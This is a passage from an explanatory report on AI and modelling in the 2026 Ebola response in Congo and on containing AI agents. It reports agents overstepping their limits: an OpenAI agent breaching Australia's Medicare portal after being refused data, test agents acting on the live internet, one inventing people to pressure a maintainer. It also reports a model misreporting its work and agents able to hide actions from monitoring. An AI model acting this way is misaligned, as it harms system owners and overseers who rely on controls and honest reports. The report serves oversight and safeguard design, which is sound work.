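The strongest evidence comes from a study in *Science* by more than 50 researchers, including some from Congo's national biomedical research institute, WHO and the University of Oxford. It used mobile phone data and statistical modelling, without a chatbot or an agent.

Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses phone data, supplied the figures on movement. Its rapid update during the outbreak, *DRC Ebola mobility* (2026), describes the method. Analysts took Vodacom subscribers who had been in the three worst-affected health zones (Mongbwalu, Bunia and Rwampara) between 3 and 23 April, and counted how many went where. The network had hundreds of thousands of subscribers in Ituri, and Flowminder released only percentages for whole health zones.

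The researchers then tested whether these journeys could predict which zones would report cases, using travel between 24 April and 24 May to predict the map of infections on 1 June (Green Prophet, 2026). Risk was higher in nearby places and also in towns 100 to 150 miles away on established travel routes. According to UA.News' *Mobility data predicted spread of Bundibugyo virus in DR Congo*, the predictions were almost flawless and beat models that used only population size.

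This partly answers Sean McDonald's doubt that models of movement would help against Ebola. The totals seem to be enough for a district officer deciding where to send test kits, since she doesn't need to know who touched whom.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The travel data ran to 24 May, only eight days before the date being predicted. Flowminder's update is dated 4 June, so responders didn't have the forecast before that date. "Almost flawless" is a journalist's summary, and it would help to know how many zones the model wrongly marked as next. A zone can report a case only if somebody tests a patient there, and laboratories tend to be on the roads that travellers use. People without phones, or on other networks, are missing from the travel data.

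Even so, travel patterns probably change slowly enough for last month's data to be useful on an outbreak's first day, if the phone company and the government have agreed the terms beforehand. The obvious next test is to use the same method to predict which zones the virus reached in the autumn. It had reached 68 zones by mid-November, which is plenty to check the predictions against.

The ten-day doubling time used earlier to calculate the effect of a delay comes from the same study. The researchers estimated it from case counts and testing data, which matters because counts rise when laboratories test more. But their estimate covers only early May to 1 June.

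### How many cases there would be

Forecasting totals is harder, because people change what they do as an epidemic grows. Between 16 July and 26 August, confirmed cases doubled about every 28 days. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 11,500 cases by 23 September, but WHO counted 7,890.

National totals also hide differences between local epidemics. *Ebola Outbreak Shows Signs Of Containment In Northeastern DRC* (Fletcher, 2026) reported in mid-September that transmission was easing in Ituri, while weekly cases in North Kivu had risen from about 100 to 200 in two weeks. A model that fitted one growth rate to the whole country would have been wrong in both provinces, even if its errors cancelled out in the national total.

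Epidemiologists often publish scenarios for this reason. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) did so for the US CDC in early June, in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. A scenario describes what would follow if, for example, responders isolated a certain share of patients quickly. It can be very useful for planning, but nobody can judge its accuracy without first establishing which scenario occurred.

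Newer AI may not improve these forecasts much. University of Oxford's *New study shows how AI can help prepare the world* summarises a 2025 review in *Nature* that is generally enthusiastic about AI for pandemics and predicts better forecasts of where outbreaks will start. But the review says foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, might only modestly improve on existing ways of modelling how fast a pathogen spreads. It also warns about unrepresentative data and about decisions based on models that nobody can inspect. AI has improved a lot since early 2025, but a better model still can't count patients who die at home without being tested.

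### The situation report in an hour

Claude played a more ordinary and perhaps more useful part in the response. Community health workers in Congo go door to door, advise families and write down illnesses, recoveries and deaths in notebooks. After the notebooks were digitised, responders used Claude to assess the entries on who had fallen ill, whom they had met and where they had been. Antena 3 attributes this account to a report by Anthropic.

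The main result is that a situation report takes an hour instead of a working day, according to Marie Roseline Belizaire, who directs emergency preparedness and response at WHO's African office. If her team writes one every day, that frees most of one epidemiologist's time, which helps when so many posts are empty. The analysis also reportedly identified potential outbreaks early enough for the authorities to send supplies in advance.

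Anthropic sells the model and Belizaire's office took part in the project, so neither is an independent source. No outside evaluation appears to be public. The hour measures only speed, and a report that leaves out one village's deaths is as quick to produce as a correct one. It also isn't clear whether the hour includes digitising the notebooks or checking the result. It would help to know how many potential outbreaks there were and how many turned out to be real.

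Checking this would take little work. On about twenty days chosen at random, an epidemiologist could write the report by hand without seeing the AI's version, and a colleague could compare both versions with the notebooks. Mistakes are also fairly easy to contain here, because a person reads the draft before anyone acts on it.

Much of the response's digital speed didn't depend on AI. RTI International's *Ebola official government surveillance and response system activated in DRC* (2026) describes the official database for cases, contacts, laboratory results and community alerts. RTI, the research institute that runs the database with US CDC funding, had it working within 24 hours of the declaration, which it attributes to staff knowing the system from the 2025 Kasai outbreak. RTI is praising its own work, but the explanation is plausible. ICT&health adds that laboratory results go into a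 shared database, so teams see new confirmed cases the same day, and that a phone-based platform collects and sorts alerts from every source. Any claim about what AI adds should use these systems as the baseline, not paper forms.

### Five outbreaks in 10,000 reports

Sorting incoming reports is the task for which AI seems best suited, and also the one where a good-sounding score can mislead most. Suppose software reads 10,000 reports, of which five describe real outbreaks. It has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the real ones, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of the rest. On average it will produce

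$$5 \times 0.95 = 4.75 \text{ true alarms}$$

$$9{,}995 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ false alarms}$$

The system therefore flags about 105 reports, and only 4.5% of them are real. Computer scientists call that share precision, and they call sensitivity recall. This system has high recall but very low precision, even though it classifies about 99% of reports correctly. A program that flagged nothing would be correct on about 99.95% of reports and never find an outbreak, so a supplier who quotes only accuracy gives the ministry almost no useful information.

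Whether 4.5% is good enough depends on how the results are used. Reading 105 reports is much easier for an officer than reading 10,000, and a few phone calls will settle many of them. But if an AI agent had permission to send warnings itself, it would send about 21 wrong ones for every right one.

Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to ten, and nearly a third of the flagged reports would then describe real outbreaks. This usually lowers recall, because a stricter filter also misses more real outbreaks. Several reports about the same outbreak give the software several chances to catch it, but they help less if they all copy one radio bulletin.

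*Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks* (2024), by researchers at the UK Health Security Agency, reports tests of five open-weight models on 17 tasks, using a score called F1 that combines precision and recall. Every model scored above 80% on some tasks, such as recognising descriptions of stomach illness, and below 60% on some harder ones. Today's models are much better, so the exact figures are out of date, but the spread between tasks is a reason to test a model on each intended use, such as a hotline in Swahili, rather than rely on an average score.

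Real outbreaks are rare, so a ministry that runs its own test may have only 20 past ones to use. If the software catches 19, its recall looks like 95%, but with so few examples the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. False alarms are much easier to measure because there are thousands of harmless reports. Suppliers will therefore tend to have precise figures for false alarms but only vague ones for missed outbreaks, which are the bigger worry.

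### Which tasks the evidence supports

The table sets out how far a ministry could reasonably rely on AI or modelling for each task at the end of 2026.

| Task | Main evidence | Who vouches for it | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting incoming reports | BEACON's four clusters; daily use of EIOS | The organisations that run them | As a first pass, if staff also read a sample of what the software discards |
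| Drafting situation reports | An hour instead of a day | WHO's African office and Anthropic | As a draft that an epidemiologist checks |
| Predicting which districts are next | The phone-mobility study | Researchers, in a peer-reviewed journal | Enough to help decide where to send tests and staff |
| Forecasting case totals | LOVS's forecasts for July | Its developer | As one estimate among several, next to a simple trend line |
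| Predicting where an outbreak will begin | LOVS's forecast of 20 April | Its developer | Not yet |
| Sending warnings without a person's approval | None from this outbreak | Nobody | Not at all |

None of this proves that AI found the 2026 outbreak sooner or shortened it. WHO's African office claims faster detection, but ICT&amp;health gives no method for that claim, and epidemic intelligence includes much human work.

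Four dates for each outbreak would largely answer this question: when someone first wrote about it, when the software flagged it, when a person first took it seriously, and when a laboratory confirmed it. If the software flags outbreaks soon after the first written report, but laboratories confirm them long after a person takes them seriously, the money should go to laboratories. WHO could start with Mongbwalu by publishing what EIOS had collected about the town before 5 May and what happened to that information.

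## Unexpected behaviour: what has happened and how it can be contained

Unexpected behaviour is an output or action that the people who approved the system neither intended nor planned for. Accuracy scores don't cover it, because they measure how well a system does its assigned job. There are four kinds of unexpected behaviour, and a safeguard against one often does nothing to prevent or limit the others.

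### Four kinds of unexpected behaviour

The most familiar kind of unexpected behaviour is a wrong output. Suppose three people ring the cholera hotline about the same sick child, and the software's summary describes a cluster of three children with watery diarrhoea. The district officer sends out a team, which loses a day but discovers the mistake on arrival. If the software instead merged three sick children into one, the officer might not send a team, and the mistake could go unnoticed.

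A system can also lose accuracy gradually when its surroundings change, as they often do in an outbreak, or when the developer changes the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a University of Michigan hospital that used software to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the software was raising too many false alarms. At the hotline, newly arrived families might use a word for cholera that the software handles badly. If they made up a tenth of callers, the overall score would barely change. A monthly test that reused the same messages would detect changes in the model but not in the callers, so the ministry would also need to check some new messages.

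An AI agent may also act outside its authorised scope. When trying to confirm a suspected case, it might request the result from the laboratory's database, be refused access, and get the file another way. Or it might text a camp leader to ask about the patient, even though it was approved only to write drafts for the officer. Both actions would exceed its authorisation even if the information were accurate.

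Finally, several agents can together produce an effect that none would produce alone. For example, a ministry, an aid agency and a news site might each run an agent. The ministry's agent summarises a rumour, the news site's agent publishes the summary, and the aid agency's agent finds two sources that agree. Officers verify signals by looking for a second source, which only works if the sources are independent. If one report in ten is false, two independent reports will both be false about once in a hundred times, but a report and its copy will both be false one time in ten. Each organisation could test its own agent thoroughly without finding the problem.

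### The Medicare portal

In the closest precedent in a health system, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The portal was an ageing system that gave researchers aggregate statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account based on emails and text messages released to parliament in November. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency in charge, that the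 agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or deleted anything.

The damage was therefore small, but it took 88 days for anyone to close the portal.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
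| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the portal going offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs, which it had begun after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its email arrived at 2.42am in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia noticed it about 36 hours later and spent several more days confirming the weakness. They rated the incident "low" in impact. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

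Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He called OpenAI's delay deeply disappointing and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to notice the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other government sites seemed normal and involved only public information. However, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has since confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state websites, including some that was not public.

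On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but he now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. This should worry anyone who runs an old health database, because a future intruder may not report the breach.

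### Two more warnings from testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

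In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

The ten runs make up 8% of the total, but this figure doesn't estimate how often a hotline would misbehave, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some tasks also contained a mistake that led the agents to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules. The runs weren't independent either. Although nobody had connected the agents, one left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

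OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over problems in more ordinary work. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often either problem occurred.

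The shelved release is partly good news, because a developer tested for the right thing and held back a product. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A ministry might well want an agent that keeps asking a caller for missing details, so it should probably test for overstepping every time it moves to a newer model, even one that reads messages better.

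### How far the comparison goes

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public record of an AI agent exceeding its authority inside a disease surveillance system. The Medicare portal held statistics on health services, and AISI's exercise did not involve health. Wrong outputs from surveillance software, such as those Google Flu Trends produced for years, are a different and much older problem.

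The circumstances also differed from those of a hotline, which would use a commercial model for a narrow, repetitive job. OpenAI's agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, and AISI had removed filters that ordinary customers can't remove. It is reasonable to argue that these incidents are poor evidence about a message sorter.

In Australia, the agent had an ordinary research task and met a refusal. In AISI's exercise, many of the agents had no permitted way to finish, as far as they could tell from their instructions, though some overstepped even when they had one. Similar obstacles are common in outbreak work, such as when a laboratory won't release a result or a governor denies that anyone is ill. An instruction that "I could not confirm this" is an acceptable answer is easy to add and may remove some of the pressure, although nobody has shown how much.

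The lack of known incidents isn't very reassuring either, because few surveillance teams appear to use agents and the agency affected by Australia's breach didn't notice it.

Read-only tools carry less of this risk because they can only read messages and show an officer a summary, so they can't warn a town or alter a record. EIOS and PDX are read-only as WHO describes them. Such tools can still produce wrong summaries and lose accuracy, and their output can mislead another organisation's agent. The software must also be technically unable to take other actions, because assigning it a read-only task isn't enough. The Medicare agent's task involved only reading, but it still left a file on the server.

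### Minimal access rights

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's digital intelligence agency, says AI can open new routes for attack through excessive system access, reliance on untrusted inputs and automated actions without adequate safeguards. All three could apply to the hotline.

Minimal access means giving the software only the permissions its job requires. It could read incoming messages and write to a folder of drafts. It would have no email account, no password for the laboratory database and no connection to the wider internet. Whoever approved the system should already have a list of permitted actions, which this safeguard enforces through technical limits.

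Withholding passwords does least to keep an AI agent out of badly defended systems elsewhere. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal without a private account. A ministry therefore also needs to block the hotline's route to other computers, and to repair or retire its old databases. The Australian government has decided to move the Medicare statistics to a better-protected site.

The ministry also cannot limit what people send to the hotline, because anyone with a phone can text it, including someone who words a message as an instruction to the software. The system can also include an invented cluster in a summary without any special permission, because it is built to write summaries.

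### How well people catch the mistakes

Most plans rely on a person to confirm an alert before it goes out. The worst case AISI reported supports this, since a human maintainer stopped the malicious code. But AISI adds that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Experiments on doctors are less encouraging. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to categorise breast scans, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

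Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of haste in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases its bad advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

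Neither experiment involved surveillance officers or text messages, and there seems to be no good study of either. As a rough guide, suppose the hotline produces 65 drafts a day, about as many alerts as a team in Nizi receives, and that 5% are wrong. An officer who caught 46% of the errors would let through

$$65 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.46) \approx 1.8 \text{ wrong alerts a day}$$

An officer who caught 90% would let through about two a week. Much of the difference may depend on whether the officer has time to open the original messages. At four minutes each, 65 checks take 4 hours and 20 minutes.

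People also stop paying attention to warnings that are usually wrong. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about prescriptions, often for good reasons. An officer who presses a confirmation button 65 times a day could easily stop paying attention to what they are confirming.

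It would help if the officer read and rated the message before seeing the software's rating. The ministry could also slip a few false drafts into the queue each week, in training mode so that none can go out, and count how many the officer catches. The count would give the ministry its own figure for how often errors are caught, so it wouldn't have to rely on one for radiologists. Airports test their screeners this way by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans.

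Even a perfect reviewer can't catch a message that the software has discarded, though, or an action that an agent takes without asking.

### Logs

A log records what the system read, wrote and tried to do, so that someone can reconstruct an incident. Without OpenAI's records, the Medicare breach might never have been discovered.

Those records sat for almost two months before anyone interpreted them correctly. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A district health office can't carry out a review on that scale. It needs a system with so few functions that a short list of alarms can cover them, triggered by events such as any outgoing message or any attempt to reach another computer. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's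 statement that OpenAI too now monitors training runs in real time, which let it tell New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours.

Given what OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, the log has to come from the surrounding software, not from the model's own account of its work. Even then it may have gaps. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. A second log on the ministry's own network would help, because an agent that evaded one log might still appear in the other. AISI discovered its incident through general network monitoring, not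 by watching the test itself.

### A named person who can stop it

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* also advises organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks of their AI. For the hotline, that might be a director in the capital, which is fine for accountability but doesn't help when something goes wrong at night. Someone on duty also needs the power to switch the system off, and needs to know that they won't be punished for a false alarm.

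Even a well-staffed company can take hours to stop an agent. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In that time, an agent at the hotline messaging one household a minute would have reached 150 households. An automatic limit, such as a halt after five outgoing messages in an hour, would stop the agent faster than any director could.

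Switching the software off doesn't undo what it has already done. The ministry would still have to contact each of those households, so it should have a correction ready in the local languages. The duty officer may also have a good reason to hesitate, because a sick child's mother could be calling at that moment. How much that matters depends on what happens to her call once the software is off.

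### A manual fallback

With a working fallback, her call goes to a person. The messages stay in an ordinary inbox that staff can open without the AI, a rota assigns someone to read them, and a paper form replaces the draft. The team practises this occasionally, on a quiet day.

Going back to reading messages by hand works only if there are enough staff. If 300 messages arrive each day and the remaining staff can read 200, 1,100 would be waiting after eleven days without the software, and one of them could be the first report from a new district. A ministry that used AI to cut its team of readers would have no real fallback, even if its plan included one. It could at least decide beforehand which messages to read first, perhaps any that mention a death.

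People's skills may also fade when they use AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so another change at the same time may explain the fall. The result is still a reason to have officers read some messages without AI every week, which would also give the ministry the fresh sample it needs to notice a gradual loss of accuracy.

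### A deadline for reporting incidents

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Several laws already require it, but their scope is narrow.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force |
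| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours, where possible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | In force |
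| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI laws concentrate on serious harm. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably met neither test. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths to which an AI system contributed indirectly, so a system that suppressed a cholera report might qualify if someone could show that this contributed to deaths. If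 a system invented a disease cluster and a market closed for a week as a result, that probably wouldn't qualify.

Australia plans to go further. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach and announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This is not yet law, and the government expects to introduce a bill in 2027. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to look at legal protection for those who report near misses. This is sensible, because an agent that tries and fails to send a false warning exposes the same weakness as one that succeeds.

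Counting from 12 August, a deadline of 15 days from discovery would have brought OpenAI's email about the June breach forward by about two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by nearly four weeks. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Such deadlines also need monitoring, because they start late if a breach is discovered late.

The AI laws in the table also require the reports to go to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, so a health ministry in central Africa might not hear for months that the model behind its hotline had failed somewhere else. The International Health Regulations contain no explicit duty to report a failure of surveillance software, even to neighbouring countries that use the same product. The ministry would therefore have to put a reporting duty in its contract, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours, a provision that partial information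 is acceptable, and the phone number of a person who will answer.

### When the service disappears

A developer that discovers dangerous behaviour may withdraw the model, which protects the public but could leave a response team without its system during an outbreak.

After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and suspended their use with tools. The pause ended after 11 days, on 1 October, when OpenAI said it had resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore seems to have applied inside the company, and there is no sign that a health agency was affected. But it shows that access to a model can be withdrawn quickly and for days at a time. AISI also cut off its own staff's access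 to the most capable models on the day it found its incident.

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also in 2026, is closer to what a ministry should plan for, because the company had already released the model. A postponed release can also do harm. A ministry that had built its autumn plans around GPT-6.1 Astra would have had nothing to install in October.

Data can become unavailable even when the model works. Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline as a precaution, so researchers who relied on it lost access through no fault of their own. The Australian Signals Directorate advises boards to accept that urgent repairs will sometimes make online services briefly unavailable. An outbreak team may find that harder to accept than most, but leaving a known vulnerability unpatched in a patient database would be worse.

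A ministry could ask for 30 days' notice before any withdrawal. That should work for a commercial decision, such as retiring an old model, but no responsible developer would promise to keep a model running for a month after finding that it attacks other people's computers.

A better precaution is a second model from a different developer, or an open-weight model running on the ministry's own machines. The ministry would have to test the backup on the same old messages, in the same languages and with the same permissions, before it was needed. The backup might well be weaker, but it may be good enough for eleven days if it can merge duplicates and move reports of deaths to the top of the list.

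## When developers and governments are liable

A backup model keeps the hotline running, but it does not help people the software has already harmed. For example, a mother reports that her child has watery diarrhoea, the software discards her message as a duplicate, and a team reaches the village five days late, after the child has died. In another district, the software counts one sick family three times, the authorities close the market for a month, and a trader loses her income. Neither mistake was intentional. In most legal systems the mother has a stronger claim than the trader, though she may struggle to find a court that will hear it.

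### What a claimant has to prove

In English-speaking countries, both women would probably sue for negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused her loss, and that the damage is of a kind the courts compensate. Under Congo's civil code, which has Belgian roots, anyone whose fault causes damage must make it good. A court there must find fault, damage and a causal link between them.

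Governments often defeat liability claims because they owed the claimant no duty of care. After a man in Ontario caught West Nile virus in 2002, his family sued the province for failing to prevent the outbreak. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in 2006 because the province owed its public health duties to the population as a whole rather than to him individually. It reached the same result in 2009 in claims by people who had caught SARS.

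A hotline has more personal contact with the people it serves. English judges have held that an ambulance service owes a duty to a patient once it accepts the call. But in 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that the police had owed no duty to a woman who rang the emergency number shortly before her former partner killed her. Much may depend on what the service tells the caller. If the hotline software tells the mother that a team is on its way, the ministry may owe her a duty that nobody there decided to take on.

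The trader's claim is difficult because the trader lost only business. In a 1966 English case, foot-and-mouth virus had allegedly escaped from a research institute, and the authorities closed the local cattle markets. The judge held that the institute owed a duty to farmers whose animals might catch the disease, but not to the auctioneers, who had also lost only business.

For the mother, causation may be the hardest part. Suppose 100 people die in villages whose reports the software buried, and doctors estimate that prompt help would have saved 30 of them. Each family can show only a 30% chance that the delay killed their relative. English courts normally require more than 50%, so all 100 families would lose, even though the delay killed an estimated 30 people. French courts compensate a lost chance, so a family there might receive 30% of the full amount. The defendant could also argue that,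 given the queue of alerts in a district like Nizi, nobody would have reached the village sooner anyway.

### Unforeseen but foreseeable

Developers and governments can be liable for harm that nobody who approved the system expected. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, and that person need not have been able to predict exactly how the harm would happen. In 1958 workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted an explosion, but the House of Lords held in 1963 that burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could play with them, and that this was enough for liability.

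By this standard a wrong summary is plainly foreseeable, since developers warn customers that their models make mistakes. At the start of 2026, it would have been harder to foresee an agent texting a village against its instructions. Since then, OpenAI's agent has entered the Medicare portal, the UK's AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned actions in its tests, and OpenAI has shelved a model partly for overstepping. A company that now gives an agent the ability to send messages would struggle to convince a judge that wrong messages were unforeseeable.

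A defendant would answer that those agents were running without the usual safeguards, or in cybersecurity tests, and that their behaviour reveals little about a commercial model sorting messages. That point is fair and may well persuade a court in a close case. A court should also judge a decision by what was known when it was made, and the developer may have known more than its customer. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach in August, but the public first heard of it in late September, so in early September the same behaviour could have been foreseeable to OpenAI but not to a health ministry.

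Foreseeing a danger also isn't the same as having to prevent it at any price. The American judge Learned Hand gave a rule of thumb in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ its size. Suppose an automatic limit on outgoing messages costs \$500, and a false warning to a town would cause \$200,000 of harm. If a reasonable estimate of $P$ is 0.1%, the expected harm is \$200 and the ministry can leave the limit out. If it is 2%, the expected harm is \$4,000 and leaving the limit out looks careless. The incidents of 2026 raise the reasonable estimate of $P$, although nobody can yet say by how much for a hotline. Few judges literally do this calculation, but most weigh the same factors.

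### Strict liability under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which means the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. It counts software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet. It covers products that companies place on the EU market, or first put to commercial use there, after 9 December 2026. A hotline in Congo is outside that market, so suppose instead that the mother lives in a reception camp for migrants where a Greek ministry uses the same system.

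She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. The directive's preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and an outbreak hotline has a similar purpose. But no surveillance tool catches everything, and software that misses 5% of real reports might be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, particularly if tired clerks would miss more.

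The preamble also says that a company that builds software capable of acting in unexpected ways should still be liable for the harm that follows. Preambles guide judges without creating separate rules, so the mother would still need to prove a defect. But the passage makes it hard for a developer to defend itself by arguing that nobody expected the behaviour.

The developer might argue instead that the hotline's summaries are information, which isn't a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a case against an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader suffered a painful reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The mother could reply that the error in her case came from the software itself, whereas the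 newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake. Her argument seems stronger, because the directive explicitly covers AI systems, but no court appears to have decided the point.

Nobody outside the company could easily prove how a language model lost a message, and the directive helps claimants with this. Once the mother has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

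A developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. With a hosted model, the period in which the defect must have been undiscoverable can last as long as the developer controls the software. After 2026, a developer could hardly claim that nobody knew agents sometimes exceed their permissions. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the test is specific to the product and the defect, so the developer might still claim that nobody could have found the particular fault. Countries may restrict the defence, and Hungary has done so for medicines.

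The trader would get nothing. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Lost income doesn't count unless it results from injury or damage, and neither privacy breaches nor discrimination count by themselves. Even if her fish rotted while the market was closed, she couldn't claim for them, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for work. It therefore covers missed outbreaks much better than false alarms, which gives a developer worried about liability a reason to make its software raise more false alarms.

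When claimants can use the new rules depends on the country. EU members had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and in early November Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as having finished. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies by itself, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older law or sue the state for its delay. National versions also differ already. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for complex cases, which makes the test easier to meet. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that claimants may look for the court most favourable to them.

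A model put on the market before the deadline stays under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Since developers update hosted models every few months, many of these models could soon fall under the new rules. Britain may make a similar change. Its Law Commission proposed on 8 October to treat software and AI as products, and will take comments until January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

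### The EU law that never arrived

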